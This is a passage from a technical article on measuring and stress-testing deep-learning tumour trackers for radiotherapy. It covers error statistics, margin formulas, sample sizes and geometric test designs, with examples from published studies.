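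The SD includes the large errors but does not distinguish constant jitter from rare jumps. A tracker that is exactly right in 96% of images and 10 mm off in the other 4%, equally often upwards and downwards, has a mean error of zero and an SD of 2.0 mm. A tracker with normally distributed errors and the same mean and SD would be at least 10 mm off in fewer than one in a million images.

Percentiles describe the large errors directly. The 95th percentile is the error that 95% of images fall at or below. For the imaginary tracker it is 0 mm, while the 99th percentile is 10 mm, so both are worth reporting. Estimating high percentiles takes many images, though. In a fraction with 500 images, the 99th percentile depends on the worst five, which may all come from one cough.

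The share of images within tolerance is easy to relate to the margin, but an error of 5.1 mm counts the same as one of 50 mm. The result also depends on how the tester defines an error. Li and colleagues describe an early clinical trial of markerless tracking with carbon ions in Japan, in which the error counted as zero whenever the tumour stayed inside the planned margin. The reported error was below 2.2 mm at the 95% confidence level. A wider margin would have lowered that figure without any improvement in the tracker.

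None of these measures depends on the order of the images. Suppose a tracker processes ten images a second for two minutes and is out of tolerance in 60 of the 1,200. If those 60 images are scattered, each error lasts a tenth of a second and a machine that takes half a second to respond will hardly react, but if they are consecutive, the beam points at the wrong place for six seconds. The longest continuous time outside tolerance distinguishes these cases, although it doesn't show how often shorter errors occur.

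### Overlap scores and delivered dose

Many trackers draw an outline of the tumour, and developers often score the outline instead of the position. The usual score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the area inside the tracker's outline, B is the area inside the true outline, and A ∩ B is the area they share. The score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap.

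Dice is a poor measure of tracking because it depends on the size of the target. A circle of the right size drawn 5 mm from its correct position scores 0.84 for a target 40 mm across and 0.39 for one 10 mm across. For the smaller target, errors of 11 mm and 100 mm both score 0 because the outlines do not overlap. Dice also penalises an outline with exactly the right centre but half the correct area, which scores only 0.67 although a beam guided by its centre would be on target.

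TrackRAD2025, a competition for software that tracks tumours on MRI-linac images, combined several measures. *Fine-tuning Segment Anything for Real-Time Tumor Tracking in Cine-MRI* (2025) lists them as Dice, the largest and average distances between the predicted and reference outlines, the distance between their centres, computing speed and the accuracy of the delivered dose. The largest distance, called the Hausdorff distance, can depend on a single stray pixel, so many studies use the 95th percentile of the distances instead.

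Human disagreement limits how small an error these measures can detect. *TrackRAD2025 challenge dataset* (2025) compared the outlines of five observers at one hospital with a consensus computed from all five. The centres of the observers' outlines were 1.2 ± 0.9 mm from the consensus centre, and the 95th-percentile distance between the outlines and the consensus was 4.2 ± 2.8 mm. A tracker with a centre error of 1.2 mm on such images is about as close to the consensus as a typical observer, and a much smaller error would mean little.

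Delivered dose is the measure closest to what happens to the patient. The tester recalculates the dose with the beam following the tracker's estimates and compares it with the plan, often by gamma analysis. For each point, the software searches for the smallest value of

γ = √((Δr / 1 mm)² + (ΔD / 1%)²)

where Δr is the distance to a nearby point in the other dose distribution and ΔD is the difference in dose between the two. The point fails if γ is above 1. The limits of 1 mm and 1% are a strict choice, and 2 mm and 2% are also common.

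Grover, Hewson and colleagues (2026) used this analysis in *Closed-loop coupling of personalised and foundation models for real-time treatment guidance* to compare networks that predict MRI images 400 milliseconds ahead, to make up for the machine's delay. They simulated a beam that followed the liver in six fractions from three patients. On average, 9.9% of points failed with no prediction and 1.5% failed with their own method. Among the competing networks, the one with the best image and outline scores failed at more than 30% of points in individual fractions. Grover and colleagues regard failure rates above a few percent as clinically meaningful. Six fractions are too few to establish how common such failures are, but the results show that the dose can be badly misplaced even when average image scores are good.

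Dose alone can hide tracking errors because it depends on the treatment plan as well as the tracker. If the plan uses a wide margin, the tumour may receive the planned dose even when tracking is poor. With the same tracker, the beam could miss the tumour if a hospital narrows the margin, so testers should report the geometric errors together with the dose.

### The robustness gap and the breaking point

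The robustness gap at severity s is

G(s) = M(s) − M(0)

where M is the chosen measure and M(0) is its value on the same images without any change. For tracking errors a positive gap means that the tracker got worse, and for Dice, coverage or the share within tolerance a negative gap does. Using the same images in both terms matters. If the stressed images came from other patients, the gap would also include any difference between the two groups.

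The tester repeats the measurement at several severities and plots M against s, with the tolerance as a horizontal line. The breaking point is the first tested severity at which M is worse than the tolerance. The following numbers, invented for illustration, describe a tracker tested on rotated scans, with a tolerance of 5 mm on the 95th percentile.

| Rotation | Mean error | 95th percentile | Gap in 95th percentile | Coverage |
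|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.2 mm | 2.6 mm | 0 mm | 99% |
| 2° | 1.3 mm | 2.9 mm | 0.3 mm | 98% |
| 4° | 1.5 mm | 3.8 mm | 1.2 mm | 96% |
| 6° | 1.9 mm | 6.5 mm | 3.9 mm | 90% |
| 8° | 1.8 mm | 5.9 mm | 3.3 mm | 71% |

The breaking point in this test is 6 degrees. The true limit lies between 4 and 6 degrees, and a test at 5 degrees would narrow it down. The mean error stays well below 5 mm, so a tester who plotted only the mean would find no breaking point. Both errors fall between 6 and 8 degrees, but only because the tracker gives no output on many more images.

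A stress test of radiotherapy software shows how much the result depends on the measure. In *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations*, Mgboh, Sultan and colleagues (2026) tested networks that plan treatments rather than track tumours. The networks predict fluence maps, which specify how intense each part of the beam should be. The researchers shifted the input scans by 3 and 5 mm, rotated them by 2 and 5 degrees, and added noise at four levels. They scored each output by its visual similarity to the correct map and by its error in total beam energy. For the energy error, they reported the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of patients exceed.

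For one older type of network, the similarity score stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 in all four tests with shifts and rotations, but the network's upper-quartile energy error doubled, from 10.5% with the 3 mm shift to 20.9% with the 5-degree rotation. A tester who looked only at similarity would have missed this increase.

In the study by Mgboh and colleagues, the most robust network had a slightly lower energy error with the 5 mm shift (5.0%) than with the 3 mm shift (5.7%). A curve of error against severity can therefore dip or cross the tolerance line more than once, so two severities are too few to locate a breaking point. They also kept the correct fluence maps fixed when they shifted the scans. Keeping the correct tumour positions fixed would be wrong in a tracker test, because the tumour moves with the scan.

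The curve for a whole group can also hide patients for whom the tracker fails at a low stress level, so it helps to find the level at which it fails for each patient and report the lowest as well as the median.

### Converting a gap into a margin

A gap of 1 mm is hard to judge on its own. One way to interpret it is to calculate how much wider the margin would have to be. The margin recipe that Moran and colleagues used has a common short form, the van Herk formula:

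M = 2.5 Σ + 0.7 σ

The factor of 0.7 assumes a typical fall-off in dose at the beam's edge (σₚ = 3.2 mm).

To obtain Σ and σ from a stress test, the tester first calculates the mean and SD of each patient's errors in one direction. *Quantifying setup uncertainty between computed tomography guidance and magnetic resonance guidance* defines Σ as the SD of the patients' means and σ as the square root of the average of the patients' squared SDs.

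This calculation can miss a serious fault. Suppose a stress pushes every estimate 2 mm towards the feet in every patient. Each patient's mean shifts by the same amount, so the SD of those means, Σ, does not change. *Target margin design through analyzing a large cohort of clinical log data*, which analyses CyberKnife records, calculates Σ from fractions without first subtracting the overall mean. For four fractions with a mean error of 2 mm each, this gives Σ = 2.3 mm, whereas subtracting the overall mean gives Σ = 0. Testers who subtract the overall mean need to report it separately and either correct it or add it to the margin.

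As an illustration, suppose that a tracker has Σ = 1 mm and σ = 2 mm on normal images, and Σ = 2 mm and σ = 3 mm under stress:

- normal images: 2.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.9 mm
- under stress: 2.5 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 7.1 mm.

Both SDs rose by 1 mm, but the systematic SD accounts for 2.5 mm of the 3.2 mm increase in the margin. The wider margin would increase the volume irradiated around a spherical 40 mL prostate from about 26 mL to about 55 mL.

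The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, that the target shifts without rotating or changing shape, that the dose distribution stays as planned when the target shifts, and that the treatment has many fractions, so random errors average out. The resulting margin covers only tracking errors. When other independent errors are included, their variances add to the tracker's. If those errors have a systematic SD of 2 mm, raising the tracker's Σ from 1 to 2 mm widens the systematic part of the total margin by 1.5 mm instead of 2.5 mm.

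Modern treatments often have too few fractions for random errors to average out, and the errors that remain act like systematic ones. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* corrects for this by replacing Σ² with Σ² + σ²/N and σ² with σ²(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of fractions. With N = 5, the illustrative margins become 4.6 and 7.9 mm. The correction suits errors that change from one fraction to the next, but not jitter between images, which averages out within a single fraction.

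Rare large errors violate the formula's assumption of normality, and the resulting margin can fail to protect any patient against them. For example, if a tracker is 20 mm off in 5% of every patient's images and exact in the rest, its Σ is zero and the formula gives a margin of about 3 mm. That is far too narrow to cover a 20 mm error, but each tumour still receives roughly 95% of its dose.

The second tracker is exact in 19 patients and follows the wrong structure throughout treatment in the twentieth. For this tracker, the formula gives a margin of about 11 mm. Nineteen patients receive a wide margin they do not need, and the beam still misses the twentieth patient's tumour. The formula is designed to protect 90% of patients, so it does not guarantee protection for one patient in twenty. When errors are pooled over all patients, the two trackers have the same mean, SD and percentiles.

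### The LEARN liver study

A clinical study from Sydney shows that an average error and an SD may reveal little. In an abstract for ESTRO's annual congress (ESTRO, 2026), Gregory Willson, Freeman Jin and colleagues describe the first use in patients of an AI markerless tracker for liver SABR, a form of radiotherapy that gives high doses in a few fractions. The tracker, which is built on a conditional GAN, ran silently during two treatment fractions for each of five patients in the LEARN study. Polymer markers near the tumour gave its true position.

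The team set two targets in advance. The system should complete every intended fraction, and at least 85% of fractions should be free of geometric miss. A fraction counted as free of miss if the tracking error stayed below the 5 mm margin for 85% of its duration. This definition is lenient, since a five-minute fraction could pass even if the tracker was more than 5 mm off for 45 seconds.

The average errors were small, at 0.3 ± 2.0 mm along the body and 0.0 ± 1.9 mm in the other direction visible in the image. The system completed all 10 fractions, with a delay of 195 ± 24 milliseconds, but only 5 of the 10 were free of geometric miss. If the true rate of fractions without a miss had been 85%, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer would have been about 1%.

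A simple calculation shows whether normally distributed errors could explain this. If the errors in both directions are normal, independent and centred on zero, with an SD of about 1.95 mm, the share of images with a combined error above 5 mm is

exp(−5² / (2 × 1.95²)) ≈ 0.04

A miss requires a share above 15%. Even if the error had a third component with the same spread, the share would be only about 9%. With hundreds of images per fraction, a tracker that behaved the same way in every fraction would hardly ever produce a miss, let alone five in ten.

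The fractions must therefore have differed, or the errors must have included more large values than a normal distribution would. Errors could still be normally distributed within each fraction if half the fractions had an SD of about 2.6 mm and the other half about 1.0 mm, which together give the reported spread. An offset lasting a whole fraction would have a similar effect, as would a tracker that was mostly accurate but lost the tumour for long stretches.

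The abstract does not give the figures needed to tell these explanations apart. It does not report errors for individual fractions, percentiles or how long the excursions lasted. It also does not state whether the five misses came from three patients or all five patients, in what share of images the tracker gave a position, or whether the SD covers all images pooled together or is an average over fractions. This last distinction greatly affects the margin, because an SD of 2.0 mm requires a 1.4 mm margin if all the scatter is random and a 5.0 mm margin if it is all systematic.

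### Errors and coverage together

Testers have to report a tracker's error together with its coverage, the share of images for which it outputs a position, because a tracker can improve either one by worsening the other. It can keep its errors small by outputting positions only for easy images, or reach full coverage by outputting guesses for the hard ones.

Zhou, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility study of deep learning‐based markerless real‐time lung tumor tracking*, report both kinds of accuracy. They trained a separate network for each of ten lung patients and each X-ray angle, using 2,250 DRRs per network. They then ran the networks on pairs of real images that a Vero machine had taken at right angles while the treatment beam was on, so each pair gave a three-dimensional position. Gold markers in the patients supplied the true position when the machine could detect them.

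| | Image pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 15,140 | 100% |
| Position from markers | 13,244 | 87.5% |
| Position from markerless tracker | 10,242 | 67.6% |
| Position from both | 8,993 | 59.4% |
| Position from both, less than 5 mm apart | about 8,420 | about 56% |

The headline accuracy is 93.6% within 5 mm, with a median error of 2.27 mm, but that percentage covers only the 8,993 pairs with both a tracked and a true position. Of the 13,244 pairs with a known true position, the tracker gave a position within 5 mm in about 64%. For most of the rest, it gave no position.

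The pooled figures also give little weight to the patients with the worst coverage. In one man, the tracker reported a position in only 24% of pairs, and more than three quarters of those positions were over 5 mm off. He contributed so few positions that his errors hardly affected the overall median. Zhou and colleagues attribute his results to severe artefacts in his planning scan, which distorted the tumour's shape in the training images. Two other patients had median errors under 2 mm but coverage below 50%, so a tracker can have a small median error even when it reports no position for most pairs.

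Coverage may also show a decline in performance earlier than the errors do. From the first fraction to the fourth, coverage fell from 75.5% to 64.2%, while the median error rose only from 2.16 to 2.42 mm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the tumour and its surroundings had changed since the planning scan. They report correlations with absolute values above 0.9 for both trends, but calculated each from four points.

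Zhou and colleagues compare their 67.6% with two commercial template-matching systems and conclude that their method performs better on small tumours. The first is XSight Lung, the CyberKnife's markerless system, for which they quote a prediction rate of 66%. The two percentages can't be compared. *Predictive Parameters of CyberKnife Fiducial-less (XSight Lung) Applicability*, the source of the 66%, counted patients, not images. Staff had preselected 133 patients with tumours of at least 1.5 cm, and the system could detect the tumour well enough in 88 of them.

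The same study gives some indirect support to the claim about small tumours. The tumours that XSight Lung could not detect had a typical volume of 6.5 cm³, compared with 15.3 cm³ for those it could, and the median in Zhou and colleagues' patients was 7.4 cm³. The study also suggests that low coverage can delay treatment. Patients whose tumours the system could not detect waited a median of 15 days to start treatment, compared with 6 days for the others.

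RapidTrack, a system made by Varian, is a closer comparison because its detection rate is a percentage of images. It found the tumour in 71% of images and was within 5 mm 95.5% of the time. However, its patients were chosen because their tumours moved by no more than 8 mm, and the treatment beam was off during imaging. In Zhou and colleagues' patients, the tumours moved by 11 to 28 mm and the beam was on. Similar scores under these harder conditions are encouraging, but only a test of both systems on the same images could show which is better.

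The fairest way to calculate the robustness gap in error is to use only images where the tracker gave a position at both severities, and to plot coverage beside it. Images where the tracker gives no position should count as outside tolerance if the beam would stay on, but if the machine would pause, they lengthen the treatment instead.

### Sample size and confidence intervals

Consecutive images of the same patient look almost alike, and so do the tracker's errors on them. A common formula estimates how many independent images a sample is worth:

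n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per fraction and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same fraction. If ρ were 0.5, the 30,000 images from Mylonas and colleagues, with 500 per fraction, would be equivalent to about 120 independent images. Even if ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about 590.

Treating comparisons from the same patient as independent produces confidence intervals that are far too narrow. If Zhou and colleagues' 8,993 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their 93.6% would run from 93.1% to 94.1%. But many of the large errors came from one of the ten patients, and one more patient like him could move the figure well outside that range. A better method is to repeatedly draw a random sample of patients, with replacement, and recalculate the measure from all of their comparisons, although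 with only ten patients the resulting interval is still rough.

Comparisons should be paired, with each patient's result under stress set against the same patient's normal result. Some patients are harder to track than others, and pairing removes that difference. For example, if the 95th-percentile error varies between patients with an SD of 1.5 mm, and the results with and without stress have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is 0.21 mm with ten paired patients and 0.67 mm with two separate groups of ten.

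Mgboh and colleagues and Grover and colleagues both used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that ranks the differences by size and checks whether improvements and declines balance out. Grover and colleagues entered one average per patient, so their sample size was 11 despite the thousands of images. They also corrected for multiple comparisons, which a stress test with many severities needs too. With five patients, as in LEARN, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.0625, so it could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the tracker got worse in every patient.

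LEARN completed all 10 fractions, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is 0.69 to 1.00. A system that completes only 69% of fractions would still complete ten in a row about once in 40 attempts (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). The result is consistent with a true rate of 1.0, as the abstract states, but so is any unbroken run of successes, however short. The interval for the proportion of fractions free of miss is twice as wide, at 0.19 to 0.81. It excludes the 85% target, but the tracker's true failure rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths of fractions.

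These intervals also treat the ten fractions as independent, although each patient contributed two. If both fractions from a patient always turned out the same way, the completion record would amount to 5 successes in 5, and the lower limit would drop to 0.48. A lower limit of 0.95 would require 72 independent successes with no failures, and 0.99 would require 368.

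## Offsets, rotations and changes in anatomy

Patients never lie on the treatment couch exactly as they did for the planning CT, and their organs also shift. A tester can reproduce these changes in a DRR by moving all or part of the CT by a known amount before computing the image. The effect on a tracker depends heavily on the direction of movement, because a flat X-ray image shows some movements clearly and others hardly at all.

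### How movements appear in the image

Mylonas and colleagues used the standard projection equation to convert a three-dimensional shift into a shift on the detector:

M = SID / (SAD − (x cos θ + z sin θ))

u = M (x sin θ − z cos θ)

v = M y

Here x, y and z are a point's position relative to the isocentre, the fixed point around which the gantry turns. The x axis runs across the patient, y along the body and z between back and front. The angle θ gives the imager's position around the patient, and u and v are the horizontal and vertical positions on the detector. The source-to-axis distance (SAD) runs from the X-ray source to the gantry's axis of rotation, and the source-to-imager distance (SID) runs from the source to the detector. M is the magnification. SAD is typically 1,000 mm and SID 1,500 mm, so an object at the isocentre appears 1.5 times its real size.

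A tumour at the isocentre that moves 5 mm parallel to the detector therefore moves 7.5 mm in the image. If it moves 10 mm towards the source, M rises only from 1.500 to 1.515 and the centre of the tumour's shadow does not move. Even for a tumour 50 mm to one side, the shadow would shift by less than 0.8 mm on the detector. The shadow also grows by 1%, which is about one pixel for a tumour 3 cm wide. A tracker can hardly measure such a movement from one image, so the test has to include other angles.

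Geometric changes fall into four types:

- A rigid offset moves the whole object without turning it. Everything in the image shifts by nearly the same amount, so the same tissues still overlap. When a patient moves 10 mm sideways, a rib 100 mm closer to the source than the tumour shifts by only about 1 mm relative to it.
- An in-plane rotation turns the object around the imaging axis, the line from the source to the centre of the detector. The picture turns like a photograph on a table, and the overlap again stays the same.
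- An out-of-plane rotation turns the object around a line parallel to the detector, which changes the overlap. A turn of 5 degrees moves the same rib by about 9 mm relative to the tumour.
- A deformation moves parts of the body by different amounts, so no single shift or rotation can undo it. Mylonas and colleagues cite measurements in which the prostate deformed by 0.6 ± 1.7 mm. Deformation of parts of the organ went along with front-to-back movement of its centre, so a prostate that has moved has often changed shape too.

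The same tilt of the patient can be in-plane at one gantry angle and out-of-plane at another. If the pelvis tips forward, an image taken from the side rotates, while in an image taken from the front, different tissues overlap. Roll, a turn around the long axis of the body, is always out-of-plane for an imager on the gantry, but it should still be the easiest rotation for a tracker trained on a full circle of angles. If a patient rolls by 5 degrees around the gantry's axis, the image is the same as one of an unrotated patient taken from 5 degrees further round, and the training set already contains such images.

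A rotation also displaces anything away from its axis. A 5-degree turn moves a point 50 mm from the axis by 4.4 mm (2 × 50 × sin 2.5°). Rotating the CT around the isocentre may therefore test an offset as well. Rotating it around the centre of the tumour avoids this and is closer to clinical practice, where staff move the couch to bring the target back into place but cannot always correct the rotation.

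### When the tumour moves and the bones do not

A tumour can be out of place because the whole patient is out of position or because the tumour has moved relative to the bones. *Dosimetric effects of anatomical changes during fractionated photon radiation therapy*, a study of pancreatic cancer, separates the two by aligning each day's scan with the planning CT twice, once on implanted markers and once on the bones, and taking the difference between the two couch shifts. In one patient the tumour lay on average 6.5 mm too far towards the feet relative to the bones, and in another 6.0 mm too far towards the head.

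Tumour and bone can also move differently within a single session. *Surface guided frameless positioning for lung stereotactic body radiation therapy* reports on 137 fractions. In each direction, the bones moved by no more than 2 mm in at least 96% of fractions, but the tumour stayed within 2 mm in only 84% to 90%. Breathing can produce far larger differences. Li and colleagues cite a case in which the diaphragm moved 38 mm while the chest wall moved 2.5 mm.

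Averages can make lung tumours look more stable than they are. *Target repositional accuracy and PTV margin verification using three‐dimensional cone‐beam computed tomography* found an average change of no more than 1 mm relative to the bones, despite large changes in individual cases. *Interfractional Variations of Tumor Centroid Position and Tumor Regression* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2014) also found average shifts below 1 mm in each direction after registering the daily scans with the planning CT. However, these are averages of signed shifts, in which opposite movements cancel out, and the mean distance moved was 5.2 mm.

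### Following the skeleton by mistake

If the body moves as one rigid block in every training image, the tumour always lies in the same place relative to the bones. If the bones are at position b and the fixed displacement from them to the tumour is r, the tumour is at b + r, and a network can locate it perfectly without using its appearance. The bones are also the easier clue because they stand out in a kV image. If the tumour moves by d relative to the bones during treatment, it is at b + r + d, but a network that relies on the bones still estimates b + r and is wrong by d.

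Shifting the whole patient cannot expose this fault, because d stays at zero. The tester has to move one and hold the other:

| Change | Tracker that follows the tumour | Tracker that follows the bones |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour moves by d, bones stay | Estimate moves by d | Estimate stays |
| Bones move by d, tumour stays | Estimate stays | Estimate moves by d |

Both tests are necessary, because a broken tracker that always returned the planned position would pass when only the bones moved but fail when the tumour moved.

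Many networks probably use both clues. Suppose a tumour moves 6 mm relative to the bones and the estimate moves 4.2 mm. The 1.8 mm error is within a 2 mm tolerance, but the tracker has missed 30% of the movement and would be 3.6 mm off if the tumour moved 12 mm. Testers should therefore report both the error and the fraction of the movement that appears in the estimate.

Mylonas and colleagues trained their prostate network only with shifts and rotations of the whole body, so it could have learned to rely on the pelvic bones. Its errors hardly grew as the prostate moved further, which is evidence against such reliance. However, the images came from patient set-up, and some of the recorded movement may have been the whole patient moving. A network that followed the bones would also have tracked that part correctly.

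### An early test with fixed bones

The 2020 phantom study by Takahashi, Oshikawa and Mori included a test in which only the tumour moved. Their training images came from the ten breathing phases of a 4D-CT. To imitate further movement, the software shifted the X-ray tube and detector together by −6 to +6 mm in steps of 3 mm, and rotated them by −2 to +2 degrees in steps of 1 degree. Five values for each of three shifts and three rotations gave 5⁶ = 15,625 images per phase, or about 156,000 in total for each view.

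The first test used a digital phantom with ribs and a spine. The tracker located a 3 cm sphere and a slightly smaller oval tumour in every image, with a maximum error of 0.25 mm. This result is probably too optimistic because the training and test images came from the same simulator.

The solid epoxy phantom had a spine but no ribs. A rod moved the tumour to 25 positions along a path of about 40 mm while everything else stayed fixed, and a laser measured its true position to within 0.02 mm. The X-ray system took images from two directions.

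| Tumour diameter | Within 1 mm, view 1 | Within 1 mm, view 2 (spine overlaps) | Largest error, view 1 | Largest error, view 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 100% | 100% | 0.5 mm | 0.8 mm |
| 2 cm | 100% | 94.7% | 0.9 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 1 cm | 73.1% | 40.3% | 1.8 mm | 30.4 mm |

An error of 30 mm means that the tracker was following something other than the 1 cm tumour. The team attributes that tumour's poor contrast to scattered radiation. For the two larger tumours, a network that always returned the same place beside the spine would have had a maximum error of at least 20 mm. Takahashi, Oshikawa and Mori conclude that their network had not merely learned the tumour's position relative to the bones.

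That conclusion is sound for movement along the tested path, but the network could have learned the path itself, because the 4D-CT had already shown the tumour moving along almost the same path past a fixed spine. The tumour moved only in the head-to-foot direction, and the team calls for tests in all three dimensions. In patients, tumours leave their usual path. *Using 4DCBCT simulation and guidance to evaluate inter-fractional tumor variance during SABR* reports that the average position of tumours in the lower lung shifted between days by up to 5.2 mm sideways and 5.9 mm front to back.

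The study also provides little evidence about set-up errors. The digital test images had no displacement, and the team placed the solid phantom by hand as close as possible to its position in the 4D-CT.

### Synthetic movement in the head and neck

Hospitals do not routinely take 4D-CTs of the head and neck, so a tracker for this region has to learn about movement from a single scan. Gardner, Ben Bouchta and colleagues (2023) simulated this movement in *Realistic CT data augmentation for accurate deep-learning based segmentation*. In some copies of the planning CT, they rotated the head around anatomical landmarks. In others, they shifted the tumour while the surrounding bones stayed still, with a gradual transition at the tumour's edge. They then trained a conditional GAN for each of 15 patients.

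The training copies contained head rotations of 5.0 to 6.4 degrees and, for tumours of the larynx, shifts of up to 7.6 mm. These were twice the largest movements that Gardner and colleagues considered realistic. The test copies used 25%, 50% and 75% of the training values. The largest test movements were therefore 1.5 times the realistic limit but still within the training range, so the study could not show how large a movement would make the tracker fail.

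The tests were also demanding because they combined movements in ways the network had never seen. Each training copy contained only one movement, while each test copy combined three head rotations and, except in the nasopharynx, two tumour shifts. However, the directions were the same in every test. For example, the head always turned to the left.

Gardner and colleagues compared the tracker with the planned outline left in its original place, which represents treatment without tracking.

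| Tumour site | Error of the tracked centre | Overlap (Dice) compared with no tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Oropharynx | 1.1 ± 0.5 mm | Better |
| Larynx | 1.0 ± 0.5 mm | No significant difference |
| Nasopharynx | 1.2 ± 1.2 mm | Worse |

Across all patients, tracking significantly reduced the error in the position of the tumour's centre. The overlap was worse in the nasopharynx, probably because these tumours hardly move relative to the skull. Gardner and colleagues therefore gave them no shift of their own, and the planned outline may already have fitted well. Without such shifts in the training data, the five nasopharynx networks could have learned to follow the bones. That may do little harm at this site, but the same training would be risky for a tumour that moves independently of the bones.

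All the test images were DRRs, and Gardner and colleagues themselves describe the study as necessary but not sufficient for clinical use.

### Later training methods

Later groups have tried to make bones a less useful clue. Terunuma, Sakae and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and controllability of patient-specific deep learning with attention-based augmentation*, altered how often structures appeared together in the training images so that the network would rely on soft tissue rather than bone. In real X-ray images of ten lung patients, the 95th-percentile error ranged from 1.3 to 3.9 mm. These errors are encouraging, but low errors alone cannot prove that a network does not rely on bone, because a tumour may stay close to its usual place.

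In *Robust Real-Time Cancer Tracking via Dual-Panel X-Ray Images for Precision Radiotherapy*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024) extended synthetic deformation to lung tumours, warping the scan in three dimensions to create more training data. Yan and colleagues instead avoided the problem by training their network across patients. Tumours lie in different places in different people, so the network cannot memorise a single position relative to the skeleton.

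Newer work also tests trackers on real changes in anatomy. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a tracker on each patient's first fraction and tested it on later days. The tracker combines X-ray images with a breathing signal from the body surface. On the later days, the 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and true outlines averaged 2.7 mm for two lung patients and 3.2 mm for five liver patients. The team augmented the training data by flipping, shifting and distorting finished X-ray images, which can imitate offsets and in-plane rotations but cannot change which tissues overlap. Testing on later days was therefore more informative than testing on images altered in this way, though the results do not separate patient displacement from changes in anatomy.

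### Choosing the range of the test

Records of set-up errors show what a tracker will meet in ordinary use:

- For the pelvis, *Simple immobilization for stereotactic radiotherapy aimed at pelvic metastases* reports SDs of 2.3 to 2.6 mm along each axis. Forward or backward tilt was within 3 degrees in 95% of fractions, and only one of 196 fractions had a rotation above 5 degrees.
- For the breast, *Study on the application of thermo-optical surface monitoring + X-ray guidance system* gives SDs of 1.7 to 2.1 mm and 0.8 to 1.1 degrees.
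- For the head, neck and brain, *Comprehensive Analysis of Set-Up Gain of 6-Dimensional Cone-Beam CT Correction Method* found that 90% of offsets were within 5.0 mm and 90% of rotations within about 2 degrees.
- Across several parts of the body, Lin and Xiao (2026), in *Research on real-time detection of radiotherapy setup errors*, found average rotations of 0.6 to 0.9 degrees in 7,539 records.

These records leave out some of the worst cases. Lin and Xiao's machine displayed pitch and roll only up to 3 degrees, and they excluded a few extreme values. The breast study discarded 30 of 175 datasets because they were incomplete or because patients had moved too much or held their breath unsteadily, which is when a tracker would be most useful.

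Gross alignment errors are rare. In *Results of an AI-Based Image Review System to Detect Patient Misalignment Errors*, Luximon, Neylon and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to flag suspicious cases among 17,612 patient alignments at two American hospitals, and physicists checked the flagged cases. They found misalignments of more than about 1 cm in 0.04% of fractions, including four previously unreported cases in which staff had aligned the patient to the wrong vertebra. The true rate may be higher, since nobody reviewed the alignments that the network did not flag.

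Alignment to the wrong vertebra is a good stress test because neighbouring vertebrae look alike. If the tumour is still in the image, a tracker that follows it would reveal the mistake by reporting an offset of a few centimetres. A tracker that follows the bones might also match the wrong vertebra and report that the tumour is in place.

Organs can also rotate more than the patient does. The pelvis rarely tilts by more than 3 degrees, but the spreads that Moran and colleagues used imply that the prostate quite often tilts by more than 10 degrees. A test range based only on bones would therefore be too narrow for the prostate.

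### A geometric test grid

The following example grid is for a tracker trained, like the one by Mylonas and colleagues, on shifts of up to 10 mm and rotations of up to 10 degrees.

| Change | What moves | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Patient offset, along each axis | Tumour and bones together | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 25 mm |
| Patient rotation, around each axis | Tumour and bones together | 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15° |
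| Relative offset | Tumour alone, then bones alone | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 mm |
| Organ tilt | Tumour alone | 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20° |
| Imager offset | Detector | 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 mm |
| Imager angle | Source and detector | 0, 0.5, 1 and 2° |

The tester should apply each change in both directions. Values inside the training range show whether the network is accurate at positions between its training examples. If the training data came in fixed steps, as in the 2020 phantom study, the test values should fall between those steps. Values beyond the range show how quickly accuracy falls, and whether the tracker stops reporting a position or returns a plausible but wrong one.

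Combinations matter because errors rarely occur one at a time. If the three offsets and three rotations are independent and normally distributed, each stays within two SDs about 95% of the time, but all six do so together only about 76% of the time. Testing every combination would be slow, though. Five values for each of the six, at 360 imaging angles, would require 5.6 million DRRs. Computing them would take almost a week at the speed of the 2020 phantom study, which took about nine hours to produce its training images for both views. A faster approach is to vary one quantity at a time to find the value at which tracking fails, and then test a few thousand random combinations. Some should follow the recorded set-up errors and others should lie near the values at which tracking fails.

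The tester should also report results separately for each imaging angle. Mylonas and colleagues found consistently lower overlap scores at oblique angles where the X-rays take a long path through the pelvis. In their patients with masked markers, the horizontal error also had a positive offset over the first half of the circle, which cannot be seen from the overall mean of 0.7 mm. Their real images were unevenly spread over the angles, but a test on DRRs can use the same number at each angle.

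A tracker should report different tumour positions for a misaligned imager and a patient offset, even when the images look the same. If the detector sits 1.5 mm too far to one side, the whole image shifts as it would if the patient had moved 1 mm. But the tumour has not moved, so a tracker that reports a 1 mm shift is wrong. Training on shifted images cannot correct this error, because the fault lies in the conversion from image coordinates to room coordinates.

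An error in the imager's recorded angle has a similar effect. If the angle is off by 1 degree, a tumour 50 mm from the isocentre along the imaging axis appears about 0.9 mm out of place, measured at the patient.

Plotting the horizontal error against the gantry angle helps a tester tell these faults apart and decide whether to retrain the network or recalibrate the imager. A horizontal displacement fixed in the patient produces an error that rises and falls like a sine wave as the gantry turns, because u in the projection equation depends on x sin θ − z cos θ. A sideways shift of the detector produces the same error at every angle.

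## Reduced imaging dose and added noise

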